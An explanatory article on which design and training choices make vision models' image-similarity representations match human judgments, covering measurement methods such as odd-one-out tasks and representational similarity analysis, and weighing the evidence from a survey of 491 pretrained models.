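# How architecture and training choices affect the match between vision models and human representations

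## Vision models and the design choices compared

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and computes numbers from it, usually to name what the image shows. Networks that name objects equally well can still differ in which images they treat as alike, and some match people better on this than others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of three photographs showing a fox, a starfish and a cat. When asked for the odd one out, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. This is because the numbers the models compute depend more on background colour and texture than on what kind of thing each photograph shows.

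A researcher feeds the network the three images, gets a list of numbers for each, and checks which two lists are most similar. The remaining image counts as the network's odd one out.

The designers of such a network choose how its parts connect, how large it is, which images it learns from and what the training rewards. The question is which of these choices make disagreements like the one over the starfish rarer. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* describes a pattern in these disagreements. Using some five million human odd-one-out judgments, researchers found that people go mainly by what an object is and what they know about it, while models rely more on visual properties such as shape and colour. The finding doesn't show whether this difference comes from the architecture, the training or both.

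### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a vision model that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. It works in layers, which are steps of computation that each take in a block of numbers and put out another. ResNet-50 is a good example because researchers still use it as a standard point of comparison. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it along with other networks.

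The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer passes 64 filters over it, each a 7-by-7 window of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where that patch of the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The filters move two pixels at a time, producing 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. Four groups of further layers apply the same kind of operation to the maps. The maps get smaller (down to 7 by 7) and more numerous (up to 2,048), and each number depends on a larger part of the original image.

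At the end, the network averages each of the 2,048 maps into a single number. The last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these numbers, one raw score per class, called logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit for class i, the probability of that class is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.

A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an image at a given layer. Researchers usually mean the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, which in ResNet-50 produces a list of 2,048 numbers. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Two photographs of sheep should be close together in that space and far from a photograph of a cake.

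A classifier's task does not guarantee that the rest of this space is arranged as a person would arrange it. The last layer has to separate lizards from the other 999 classes, which it can do whether lizards lie next to cats or next to fruit. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. In their account, models capture the similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, fairly well, but are much less systematic about broad relations, such as the one between dogs and fish, which look different but are both animals.

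*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Human alignment is the case where one of the systems is people. For a vision model, it is how closely the similarities among images in the model's representation match the similarities that people report.

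### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, slide small filters over an image. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related, since each filter covers only a small patch, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, since the network applies the same filter at every position. These assumptions, which favour some solutions before the network has seen any data, are called its inductive bias.

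The VGG networks, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, are the simplest of the three convolutional families that matter most here. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built them almost entirely from 3-by-3 filters, in versions with 11 to 19 layers. Three such layers in a row cover the same area as a single 7-by-7 filter with 27 weights instead of 49, and they allow a nonlinear step after each layer. Two layers of 4,096 numbers each come before the class scores, so a representation taken from either layer is about twice as long as ResNet-50's.

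Adding more layers to a plain design like this eventually increases its errors. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one made more errors, even on its own training images. They addressed this with shortcut connections, which add a block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x). The layers then have to learn only the change F(x), which can be pushed towards zero if no change is useful. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had an error rate of 25.0%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer one, and the ResNet family grew to 152 layers.

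Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a search program to find a small base network, scoring candidates on both accuracy and amount of computation. They then enlarged the best one in depth, width (the number of maps per layer) and input image size together. For each rough doubling of the computation, the depth grows by a factor of 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the side of the image by 1.15. The smallest EfficientNet slightly outscores ResNet-50 on the standard test with about a fifth of the weights. Because members of the family never differ in depth alone, it is hard to isolate the effect of depth on human alignment by comparing them.

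### Vision transformers

Vision transformers drop most of the built-in assumptions. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to pieces of images instead of words. Their network, ViT, cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the Base version) and adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also adds an extra list, the class token, to the front of the sequence. The layers then apply self-attention, in which the network computes how relevant every other patch is to each patch and mixes their lists in those proportions. Patches at opposite corners can therefore influence each other from the first layer on. After the last layer, the class token represents the whole image.

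Position codes start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network needs a lot of data to learn spatial relations. With about 1.3 million training images and no strong regularisation, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers fell a few percentage points short of ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks of the time.

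The Swin Transformer (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restores some of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. It starts from much smaller patches, 4 pixels on a side, and restricts attention to local windows of 7 by 7 patches. In the next layer the windows shift by about half their width, so information can cross the previous window borders. At three points the network merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one, so its feature maps shrink in stages to the same resolutions as a ResNet's. Swin uses transformer operations, but its layout owes much to convolutional networks. The distinction between convolutional networks and transformers is therefore coarse, and a comparison between the two families depends a good deal on which models represent them.

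### What training decides

A network's architecture determines which operations it performs, in what order, and how many weights it has. Training sets the values of those weights, which mostly start out random. In each training step, the network processes a batch of images (256 for both VGG and ResNet), a formula scores its output, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that improves the score. VGG's training took 370,000 steps.

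Training adjusts a network to optimize a formula called the training objective. Ordinary classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Other objectives need no class labels. In contrastive learning, for example, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar ones to copies of different images. Image/text models learn to match pictures with their captions.

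Augmentation means altering the training images at random. Simonyan and Zisserman cropped them, mirrored them and shifted their colours without changing the labels, so a network gains less from relying on exact position or hue. Regularisation is any method of keeping a network from fitting its training images too closely. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step.

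These training recipes differ between architectures, which complicates comparisons between finished networks. Simonyan and Zisserman trained VGG with dropout and a weight decay of 0.0005. Kaiming He and colleagues trained ResNet without dropout, used a weight decay of 0.0001, and added a normalisation step that the original VGG networks lack. If one of these pretrained networks agrees better with people than the other, the difference could come from the recipe, the architecture, or both. Cleaner evidence comes from matched pairs of trained models meant to differ in only one design choice.

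Models also differ in the images they are trained on. The usual training set is ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 non-overlapping classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021, *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*). The larger set is messier. Its labels come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Each image has only one label, and the label's level in the hierarchy varies, so one photograph of a cow can be labelled "cow" and another "animal". Some classes contain thousands of images and others fewer than ten. Ridnik and colleagues removed every class with fewer than 500 images, which eliminated about half the classes but only 13% of the images.

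Developers mostly use ImageNet-21k for pre-training. They train a network on this large dataset, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each class in the smaller task, and then fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the smaller dataset. A network that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k may therefore have learned much of its representation from a far wider range of categories.

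Knowledge distillation also changes what a network learns from, by training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) points out that the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, a classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

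The remaining choices concern the network's structure. Depth is the number of layers with weights. Pruning removes weights or whole filters to make a network smaller and faster, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. ResNets do this after every convolution.

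### Where the evidence disagrees

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 pretrained vision models with human similarity judgments. Alignment was higher in models that used distillation or were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and in some families it was higher in deeper or larger models. It was lower in VGG models with batch normalisation and in pruned EfficientNet models. The earlier *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) concluded that architecture and scale have "essentially no effect" on alignment, and that training data and objective matter much more.

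The two studies' findings are compatible on data but differ on depth and size. They also differ on architecture, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that whole families of networks clustered at high or low alignment.

In a more recent study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner (2026) broke down the similarities that 162 models compute into a small set of dimensions and estimated how often each dimension recurs across models. Differences in architecture, objective, training data and size did not explain why some dimensions appear in almost all models, but models with more of these common dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better. This result fits neither position neatly, and it bears on the dispute only indirectly because Mahner sought to explain why models share dimensions, not why their alignment scores differ.

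## How agreement with human representations is measured

The two studies that disagree about depth and architecture also measured human alignment differently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared their 491 models with people's ratings of pairs of images, while Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on odd-one-out choices. Both teams took judgments from people, fed the same images to a network, computed how similar its representations of those images were, and expressed the match with the human judgments as a single number. Each step involves choices, some of which change which model scores highest.

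### Pairwise ratings

The simplest approach is to ask people how alike two images are. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) assembled six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Online participants rated all 7,140 pairs in each set from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). The researchers collected 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people, ten for each pair, and averaged the ten. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used these ratings to score each model on each set, then averaged the six scores.

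Ratings record how large a difference is as well as its direction. But they depend on how people use the scale, and one person may give a 7 where another gives a 5. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. A set of 1,854 images would have 1.7 million pairs, each needing several raters.

Participants only compared images within a set, so the ratings, except those for the mixed set, test fairly fine distinctions. They test whether a network represents the similarity between chairs and tables as people do, for example, rather than whether it distinguishes furniture from fruit.

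### Odd-one-out choices

Broad distinctions matter more in THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of easily named objects. In its odd-one-out task, people choose among three images that always come from different categories, so they don't have to interpret a rating scale. Their choices still give a graded measure of similarity, which *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines as the probability that people pair two images when the third image is varied many times.

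Muttenthaler and colleagues used 1.46 million of these choices, made by 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) later enlarged the set to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. That is still less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of the 1,854 images.

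People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone would pick the candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. A network that always gives the same answer to a triplet can't match everyone who sees it. The best score that human disagreement allows is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, the THINGS researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets, which gave a ceiling of 67.22%, plus or minus about one point. Guessing gives 33.3%, about 34 points below the ceiling, so a model that scores 50% is roughly halfway between the two.

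Much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the two answers matched 86.34% of the time, though memory may have inflated this figure because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets after the original. A model that scores close to 67% agrees with a crowd's pooled answers about as well as is possible with these data, but it could still miss much of how any one person sees the images.

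### Arranging images on a screen

A third method, the multi-arrangement task, collects many similarities at once. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) had people drag small pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflected how dissimilar they were. One arrangement isn't enough because a flat screen can't show every pattern of similarity. For example, four images that are all equally dissimilar can't all be placed the same distance apart in two dimensions. Each person therefore arranges several subsets of the images. An algorithm picks the subsets that provide the most useful evidence, and the method combines the layouts into one dissimilarity estimate for each pair.

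Muttenthaler and colleagues checked their THINGS results against two datasets of this kind, each from 20 people. One covers 118 natural images and the other 144 images, three for each of 48 object categories. Their conclusions about architecture and training held on both, so they are less likely to be a quirk of the odd-one-out task.

Different tasks for measuring perceived similarity can give different results. *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures* (Richie, White and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the distances at which people placed items and pairwise similarity ratings, even though each method's reliability was above 0.9. The items were words, so the figure may differ for images. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight tasks with 100 online participants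 each. For photographs of natural objects, reaction-time tasks mostly reflected visual features, sorting tasks mostly reflected meaning, and choice tasks reflected both. A network that groups images by shape and colour could therefore match human judgments better on one task than on another.

### From a representation to an odd one out

To score a network on the odd-one-out task, a researcher first needs the similarity between each pair of representations. If x_i and x_j are the lists of numbers for images i and j, their cosine similarity is

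s_ij = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

The dot product x_i · x_j multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ‖x_i‖ is the length of x_i, which is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the two lists.

The choice between the dot product and cosine similarity matters when some images produce much larger numbers than others. For the lists (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (3, 3), the first is closer to the third by dot product (3 against 0.8) but closer to the second by cosine similarity (0.8 against about 0.71). Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always matched human choices at least as well as the dot product. Their later work on abstraction levels used the dot product, so scores from the two studies are not strictly comparable.

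In each triplet, the item outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Suppose people give a toy car and a real car a similarity of 0.9, the toy car and a teddy bear 0.8, and the real car and the teddy bear 0.1. The two cars are the most similar pair, so the teddy bear is the odd one out. It is also the odd one out for a network with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same pairs. Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's answer, computed from its unmodified representation, matches the person's.

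This score ignores how close the decision was. A softmax, the same function that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities, brings that information back. For a triplet i, j, k, the probability that i and j are the chosen pair is

p(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

In the example, the network's similarities give the two cars a probability of about 37%, barely above chance, and the human similarities give them about 42%, but accuracy is the same in both cases.

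### Fitting a linear map to human choices

A network may contain the information that people use but give it the wrong weight. It might, for instance, devote many numbers to texture and only a few to whether something is alive. To test for this, researchers fit a linear map, a matrix W that stretches, shrinks and mixes the numbers in a representation, and recompute the similarities as

s_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j)

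They choose W to make the human choices as probable as possible under the softmax formula. For n human choices, this means minimising

−(1/n) Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the n choices and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in W. The second term is a penalty that discourages large entries, and λ sets its strength. Without it, the map could simply memorise the data. For a ResNet-50 representation of 2,048 numbers, W has about 4.2 million entries, nearly ten times the number of choices available for fitting it.

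Probing accuracy is the odd-one-out accuracy after this fitting, measured on images not used in it. Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects into three parts, fitted the map on two and tested it on the third. To keep the two sets separate, they discarded every triplet that mixed training and test objects. This left about 433,000 choices for fitting and 54,000 for testing, together a third of the total.

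Peterson and colleagues' results show why holding out whole images is worthwhile despite that drawback. They used a simpler map that only rescales each feature by its own weight, and measured success as R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model accounts for. On the furniture set, their fitted VGG network reached an R² of 0.67 when the test pairs were new but the images were not. That is slightly higher than the reliability of the human ratings, 0.65. When the test images were new as well, R² fell to 0.35.

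A map fitted to one category may also fail to generalize to others. Weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted to fruit ratings gave an R² of 0.14 on the animal ratings, compared with 0.58 for the unmodified VGG network. Weights fitted to five of the six sets together did generalize to the sixth.

### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Ratings and arrangements give a number for every pair of images, so researchers usually compare them with a model through representational similarity analysis. They enter the human similarities for n images in an n-by-n table and fill a second table of the same size from the network's representations. They then correlate the entries below the diagonal in the two tables, which cover each pair once. This way, they don't have to match any single number in the network to anything in a person's head. They can also compare networks with different numbers of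 values per image, since a network with 768 and one with 2,048 both yield a table of the same size. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their overview of representational alignment, trace the comparison of two sets of relations to work by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman in 1970.

The result depends on the type of correlation. If h stands for the human similarities, m for the model's, and h̄ and m̄ for their means, the Pearson correlation is

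r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the similarities counts.

In the toy car example, the human similarities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the model's were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. For the Pearson correlation, the human values differ from their mean by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and the model's by 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The top of the fraction is 0.08 and the bottom is about 0.087, so the correlation is about 0.92. It is below 1 because people see the real car and the teddy bear as far less alike than the other two pairs, whereas the model's three similarities are evenly spaced.

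Sucholutsky and Griffiths also used a third measure, triplet alignment, in which each question is whether image A is closer to B than to C. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, compared with 33.3% on odd-one-out questions. They worked out people's answers from the averaged ratings and counted how often the model's answers matched. A set of 120 images yields 842,520 such questions.

Triplet alignment is stricter than odd-one-out accuracy in that it also depends on the order of the two lower similarities. If the model in the example swapped them, placing the teddy bear closer to the real car than to the toy car, the teddy bear would still be the odd one out. But the model would get one of the three closer-than questions wrong, and its Spearman correlation with people would drop from 1 to 0.5.

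Across the 491 models, Spearman and triplet alignment correlated at 0.992, so they rank models almost identically. This is expected, because both use only the order of the similarities. Pearson and triplet alignment correlated less strongly, at 0.824. Their top five models evidently differed, since the five with the highest Pearson alignment correctly classified 59.9% of a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 44.6% for the five with the highest triplet alignment.

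Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that Pearson alignment had the strongest overall relationship with how well models learned and generalised, and took this as a sign that the sizes of people's ratings carry useful information. But the sizes are also the part of a rating most easily affected by differences in how people use the scale, so neither type of correlation is simply better.

### How layer and fitting change the ranking

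How well a network matches human choices depends on which layer is measured. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that late layers generally did better than early ones, but the best late layer depended on the training objective. For classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the logits consistently did better than the penultimate layer. For networks trained with other objectives, the penultimate layer was often better. A study that used only the penultimate layer would therefore put ordinary classifiers at a disadvantage.

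To avoid this, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored both layers of each supervised ImageNet model and reported the higher result. They scored self-supervised and image/text models at only one layer, chosen in advance. This gives supervised models a small advantage in the zero-shot comparison.

Fitting a linear map largely reverses the pattern, and the penultimate layer then nearly always does best. Peterson and colleagues saw something similar in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, where agreement with fitted weights rose from layer to layer, peaked at the last layer before the class scores, and fell for the class probabilities. A list of 1,000 class scores may already group images in a way that suits human choices, but it gives a linear map fewer values to weight than the 4,096 in the layer before it.

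Fitting can also reverse the order of two models. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, a 16-layer VGG network had a zero-shot accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 46.7% for a large vision transformer from CLIP, OpenAI's family of image-text models. After fitting, the transformer's probing accuracy was 60.6% and the VGG network's was 55.9%. Across all their models, zero-shot and probing accuracy correlated at 0.774 for the penultimate layer.

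Zero-shot accuracy measures whether the similarities between images in a network's unmodified representation resemble those people perceive. Probing accuracy measures whether a linear map can transform the representation so that they do. Zero-shot accuracy is therefore more direct evidence of how a design choice affects the representation itself.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

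Another weakness of probing accuracy is that quite different networks can make nearly the same predictions once each is adjusted to fit the human data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how serious this problem is in simulated experiments where they knew the right answer.

One study fitted a full linear map from each of 20 vision models to about 4.5 million human choices from the THINGS dataset. It then adjusted the softmax probabilities so that each model's simulated answers were as variable as people's, using a noise ceiling of 67.8%. Next, it used one model to generate answers in place of the human participants, fitted all 20 models, including that one, from scratch to these simulated answers, and tested them on new images. If probing accuracy identifies the right model, the model that generated the answers should have the highest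 accuracy.

The method often failed to identify the right model. It succeeded less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Picking at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but it was unreliable even with a large dataset.

The errors were also biased toward one model, a ResNet-50 from the CLIP family, which repeatedly came first on data that other models had generated. Avitan and Golan reduced every representation to 500 numbers to test whether models with longer representations had an advantage because their bigger maps gave them more freedom to fit. Recovery did not improve. They found that a model was harder to recover if fitting had greatly changed its pattern of similarities, or if its fitted representation spread its variation over many dimensions.

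In a larger version of the experiment with 30 models, Avitan and Golan tested only whether the model with the highest probing accuracy was of the same broad type as the model that produced the data. With 4.2 million triplets, the two models had the same type of training objective 73.7% of the time and the same type of architecture (convolutional network or vision transformer) 70.3% of the time. Ranking first in probing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people's representations resemble those of one architecture family more than the other.

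The exact percentages depend on which models are compared, and they count only which model came first, not by how much. They are a reason to doubt narrow leads most of all, and narrow leads are common in practice. On the real THINGS data with a full map, several of the 20 models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulated ones in one respect, because the human visual system is not among the candidate models.

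Restricting the map makes the models easier to tell apart, but it also makes their predictions worse. Avitan and Golan found this trade-off at every step as they went from a full matrix to smaller maps, single weights, and finally no fitting at all. They suggest choosing images on which the models disagree, which could tell the models apart without making their predictions worse.

### How far different measures agree

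Besides using similarity judgments, researchers compare vision models with people by looking at their recognition errors, or by comparing a network's activations with brain recordings. If all these methods measured one underlying quality, a model that did well on one should tend to do well on the others.

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, found that models that score well on one alignment measure have only a weak tendency to score well on others. They started from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines comparisons with primate brains and behaviour. Across the 80 models with scores on all 69 measures considered, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. Some pairs were negatively correlated, so a model that looked more human on one measure tended to look less human on the other.

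They also computed odd-one-out scores for 42 models. The scores correlated more strongly with measures based on the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of visual processing, than with other measures of behaviour. This is surprising, since people's odd-one-out choices depend heavily on what an object is, and the primary visual cortex responds to simple features such as edges. But the finding is tentative, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant and 25 of the 42 models came from three groups of closely related networks. The sample also had no vision transformers or image/text models.

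Ahlert and colleagues assume that the measures are sound and conclude from the low average correlation between them that alignment with human perception has several distinct dimensions. The correlation could also be low because some measures are noisy or flawed, and its value alone can't distinguish these explanations.

When several measures are combined, the ranking of models depends on how they are averaged. Brain-Score averages the raw scores, and the behavioural scores dominate the result because they vary more than the neural ones. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural measures. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

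## What a survey of 491 pretrained models found

All 491 models in the survey by Sucholutsky and Griffiths came from PyTorch Image Models (timm), a public library of trained networks. The researchers downloaded the networks and, without further training, scored them on the six sets of rated photographs, using a rented server without graphics processors. They mainly wanted to test how human alignment relates to learning from few examples, and the findings about design choices were a by-product.

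### The five findings

Sucholutsky and Griffiths list five patterns, starting with the one that has the most supporting evidence:

1. Distilled models had higher human alignment than versions trained without a teacher.
2. In some families, deeper or larger models had higher alignment.
3. Models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had higher alignment than models trained only on ImageNet-1k.
4. VGG models with batch normalisation had lower alignment than those without it.
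5. Pruned EfficientNet models had lower alignment than the full versions.

The order doesn't show how large the effects are. Distillation could come first because it raises alignment slightly in many models, and pruning could come last even if it lowers alignment a lot in a few. The paper gives no effect sizes for any of the five, so a reader can't tell whether pruning lowers a model's correlation with people by 0.01 or by 0.1. Sucholutsky and Griffiths put the full results in the supplementary material, which readers could use to work out the differences between individual models.

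### Clusters of related models

Some families also clustered at one end of the scale. MobileNets, small convolutional networks built for phones, had low to medium alignment. NFNets, convolutional networks designed to train without batch normalisation, had high alignment. BEiT, a vision transformer pre-trained to predict the content of hidden image patches, had very low alignment. Going by model names, the list contains 14 MobileNets, 7 NFNets and 4 BEiT models.

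*Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) scored about 560 models from the same library on three of the six image sets (animals, furniture and vegetables), using the Pearson correlation with human ratings. Swin had the highest average among the image models, at 0.66, followed by ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, at 0.64. Three families without batch normalisation, including the NFNets, averaged between 0.59 and 0.62. BEiT and EfficientNet did poorly despite their high accuracy on ImageNet.

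These results fit the clusters but don't independently confirm them, because Sucholutsky and Griffiths worked on both studies, and the studies used the same library and some of the same ratings.

Most of the gaps between families are also small. In Marjieh and colleagues' ranking, the average score falls only from 0.62 in third place to 0.56 in twentieth. Within each family in that range, scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.12 across image sets and model variants. A family's exact rank therefore means little, although the difference between the top and bottom of the whole list may still be real.

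A cluster also doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. MobileNets are all small, so their low scores could come from their size. BEiT is a transformer, but ordinary vision transformers averaged 0.58 in the same ranking, so BEiT's unusual pre-training is the more likely cause. The word "family" can also refer to either architecture or training. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sorts 170 models from the library into 36 families and goes by training objective when the two conflict, so a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method counts as a CLIP model.

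### How many matched pairs there are

Matched pairs of models provide the strongest evidence available from the survey. Readers can count these pairs in the published list because most model names show how a model differs from related ones. For example, `vgg16` and `vgg16_bn` are the same 16-layer network without and with batch normalisation.

| Finding | Matched pairs | Models | Odds of all pairs agreeing by luck |
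|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 18 | 14 XCiT, 4 ResMLP | 1 in 262,144 |
| Depth or size | No single count | Series such as VGG with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers | – |
| ImageNet-21k pre-training | 6 | 3 EfficientNetV2, 2 ConvNeXt, 1 ResMLP | 1 in 64 |
| Batch normalisation in VGG | 4 | VGG with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers | 1 in 16 |
| Pruning in EfficientNet | 5 | EfficientNet B1, B2, B3, ES and EL | 1 in 32 |

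XCiT is a vision transformer that applies attention between features instead of between patches. ResMLP uses linear layers in place of convolution and attention.

The last column gives the probability, (1/2)^n, that all n pairs would favour the reported direction if the design choice made no difference and either model in a pair were equally likely to have the higher alignment. This is the best case for each finding, since it assumes that every pair did agree and that the pairs are independent. Even then, four VGG pairs would all agree by chance one time in 16, which misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. A large and consistent difference within the pairs would be more convincing, but checking for one requires the effect sizes.

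The counts roughly follow the authors' order, except that pruning has one more pair than batch normalisation. They also show why the last two findings are so narrow. The only plain with-and-without pairs for batch normalisation are VGG models, so the survey can't show whether it affects other networks in the same way. The list has two further pruning pairs, both from a ResNet variant called ECA-ResNet, which could serve as a small test outside the EfficientNet family.

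Depth and size are harder to count because models come in series. The VGG models differ only in their number of layers, so they are more informative about depth than the EfficientNets, which also differ in width and image size.

### Why a pair is better evidence than a trend

Suppose a model's human alignment, a, is the sum of four parts:

a = D + F + R + e

D is the contribution of the design choice in question, F that of the model's family, R that of its training recipe, and e that of everything else, including the random starting weights. For two models from the same family with the same recipe, F and R cancel:

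a₁ − a₀ = (D₁ − D₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

For two models from different families, the differences in F and R remain, and alignment scores alone can't separate them from the difference in D, a problem called confounding. For example, if a newer training recipe raised alignment by 0.05 and developers used it mainly for large networks, large networks would look more human-like even if size had no effect.

Confounding can also arise within a model family. Judging by their names, 41 of the survey's models are XCiT models. The 14 undistilled ones all take images 224 pixels wide, but 13 of the 27 distilled ones take images 384 pixels wide. Comparing the average of all distilled models with that of all undistilled ones would therefore mix the effect of distillation with that of image size. Comparing only the 14 pairs of distilled and undistilled models at 224 pixels avoids this.

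Such confounding could easily arise in this library. Marjieh and colleagues note that its models date from 2014 to 2022 and differ in training images, procedures and objectives. For instance, some were trained only on ImageNet-1k, and others also on Instagram photographs.

The list of models could also help measure how much the training recipe matters, because it includes the same architectures trained in different ways. ResNet-50 appears several times, including as `resnet50`, `tv_resnet50`, `ssl_resnet50` and `swsl_resnet50`. The first two are ordinary classifiers from different sources, while the other two also learned from large collections of images without hand-made labels. EfficientNet sizes B0 to B7 each appear in three versions with different training. If versions of one architecture differed in alignment as much as whole families do, the family clusters would be weak evidence about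 the effect of architecture.

Matched pairs also have weaknesses. A model's name may not record every difference in training, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Each version is usually a single trained network, so part of the gap within a pair could be chance variation between training runs. One label can also cover several changes. A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has been trained on more images and more classes than its partner, and usually for longer, so the six pairs can't show which of these differences matters.

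The formula also assumes that a design choice adds the same amount in every model family. If distillation helped XCiT but not convolutional networks, all 14 XCiT pairs could show a benefit that would not extend to a ResNet.

### Why 491 models are not 491 observations

Models from one family tend to have similar scores because they share an architecture, a recipe and often a development team. A second XCiT model therefore tells a researcher less than the first model from an unrelated family. If n models belong to one family and their scores have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information about the average as

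n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. With ρ at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 41 XCiT models would count as about two. The list also has 63 models with "efficientnet" in their names. Together the two groups make up about a fifth of the survey.

The same problem affects the 18 distillation pairs. They come from only two families, so a quirk in how the XCiT developers trained their distilled models would show up in 14 pairs. The six pairs for ImageNet-21k pre-training cover three families, so that evidence is more varied than the small number of pairs suggests.

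Ignoring these family ties also makes correlations look more certain than they are. Marjieh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between human alignment and the logarithm of the number of weights across their image models. With 569 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.32 to 0.46. If family ties reduced the sample to the equivalent of 36 independent models, one for each family in *Geometric Stability*, it would be about 0.07 to 0.64. The correlation would still likely be positive, but it could be anything from negligible to strong.

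Marjieh and colleagues noted that the link with size could arise because newer models tend to be both larger and better at vision tasks in general. They found a weaker correlation, 0.26, between ImageNet accuracy and human alignment. They concluded that architecture and number of weights predict alignment better than accuracy does, but said further analysis was needed to identify which architectural components matter. Accuracy is a rough stand-in for the quality of a training recipe, so this check doesn't rule out confounding by recipe.

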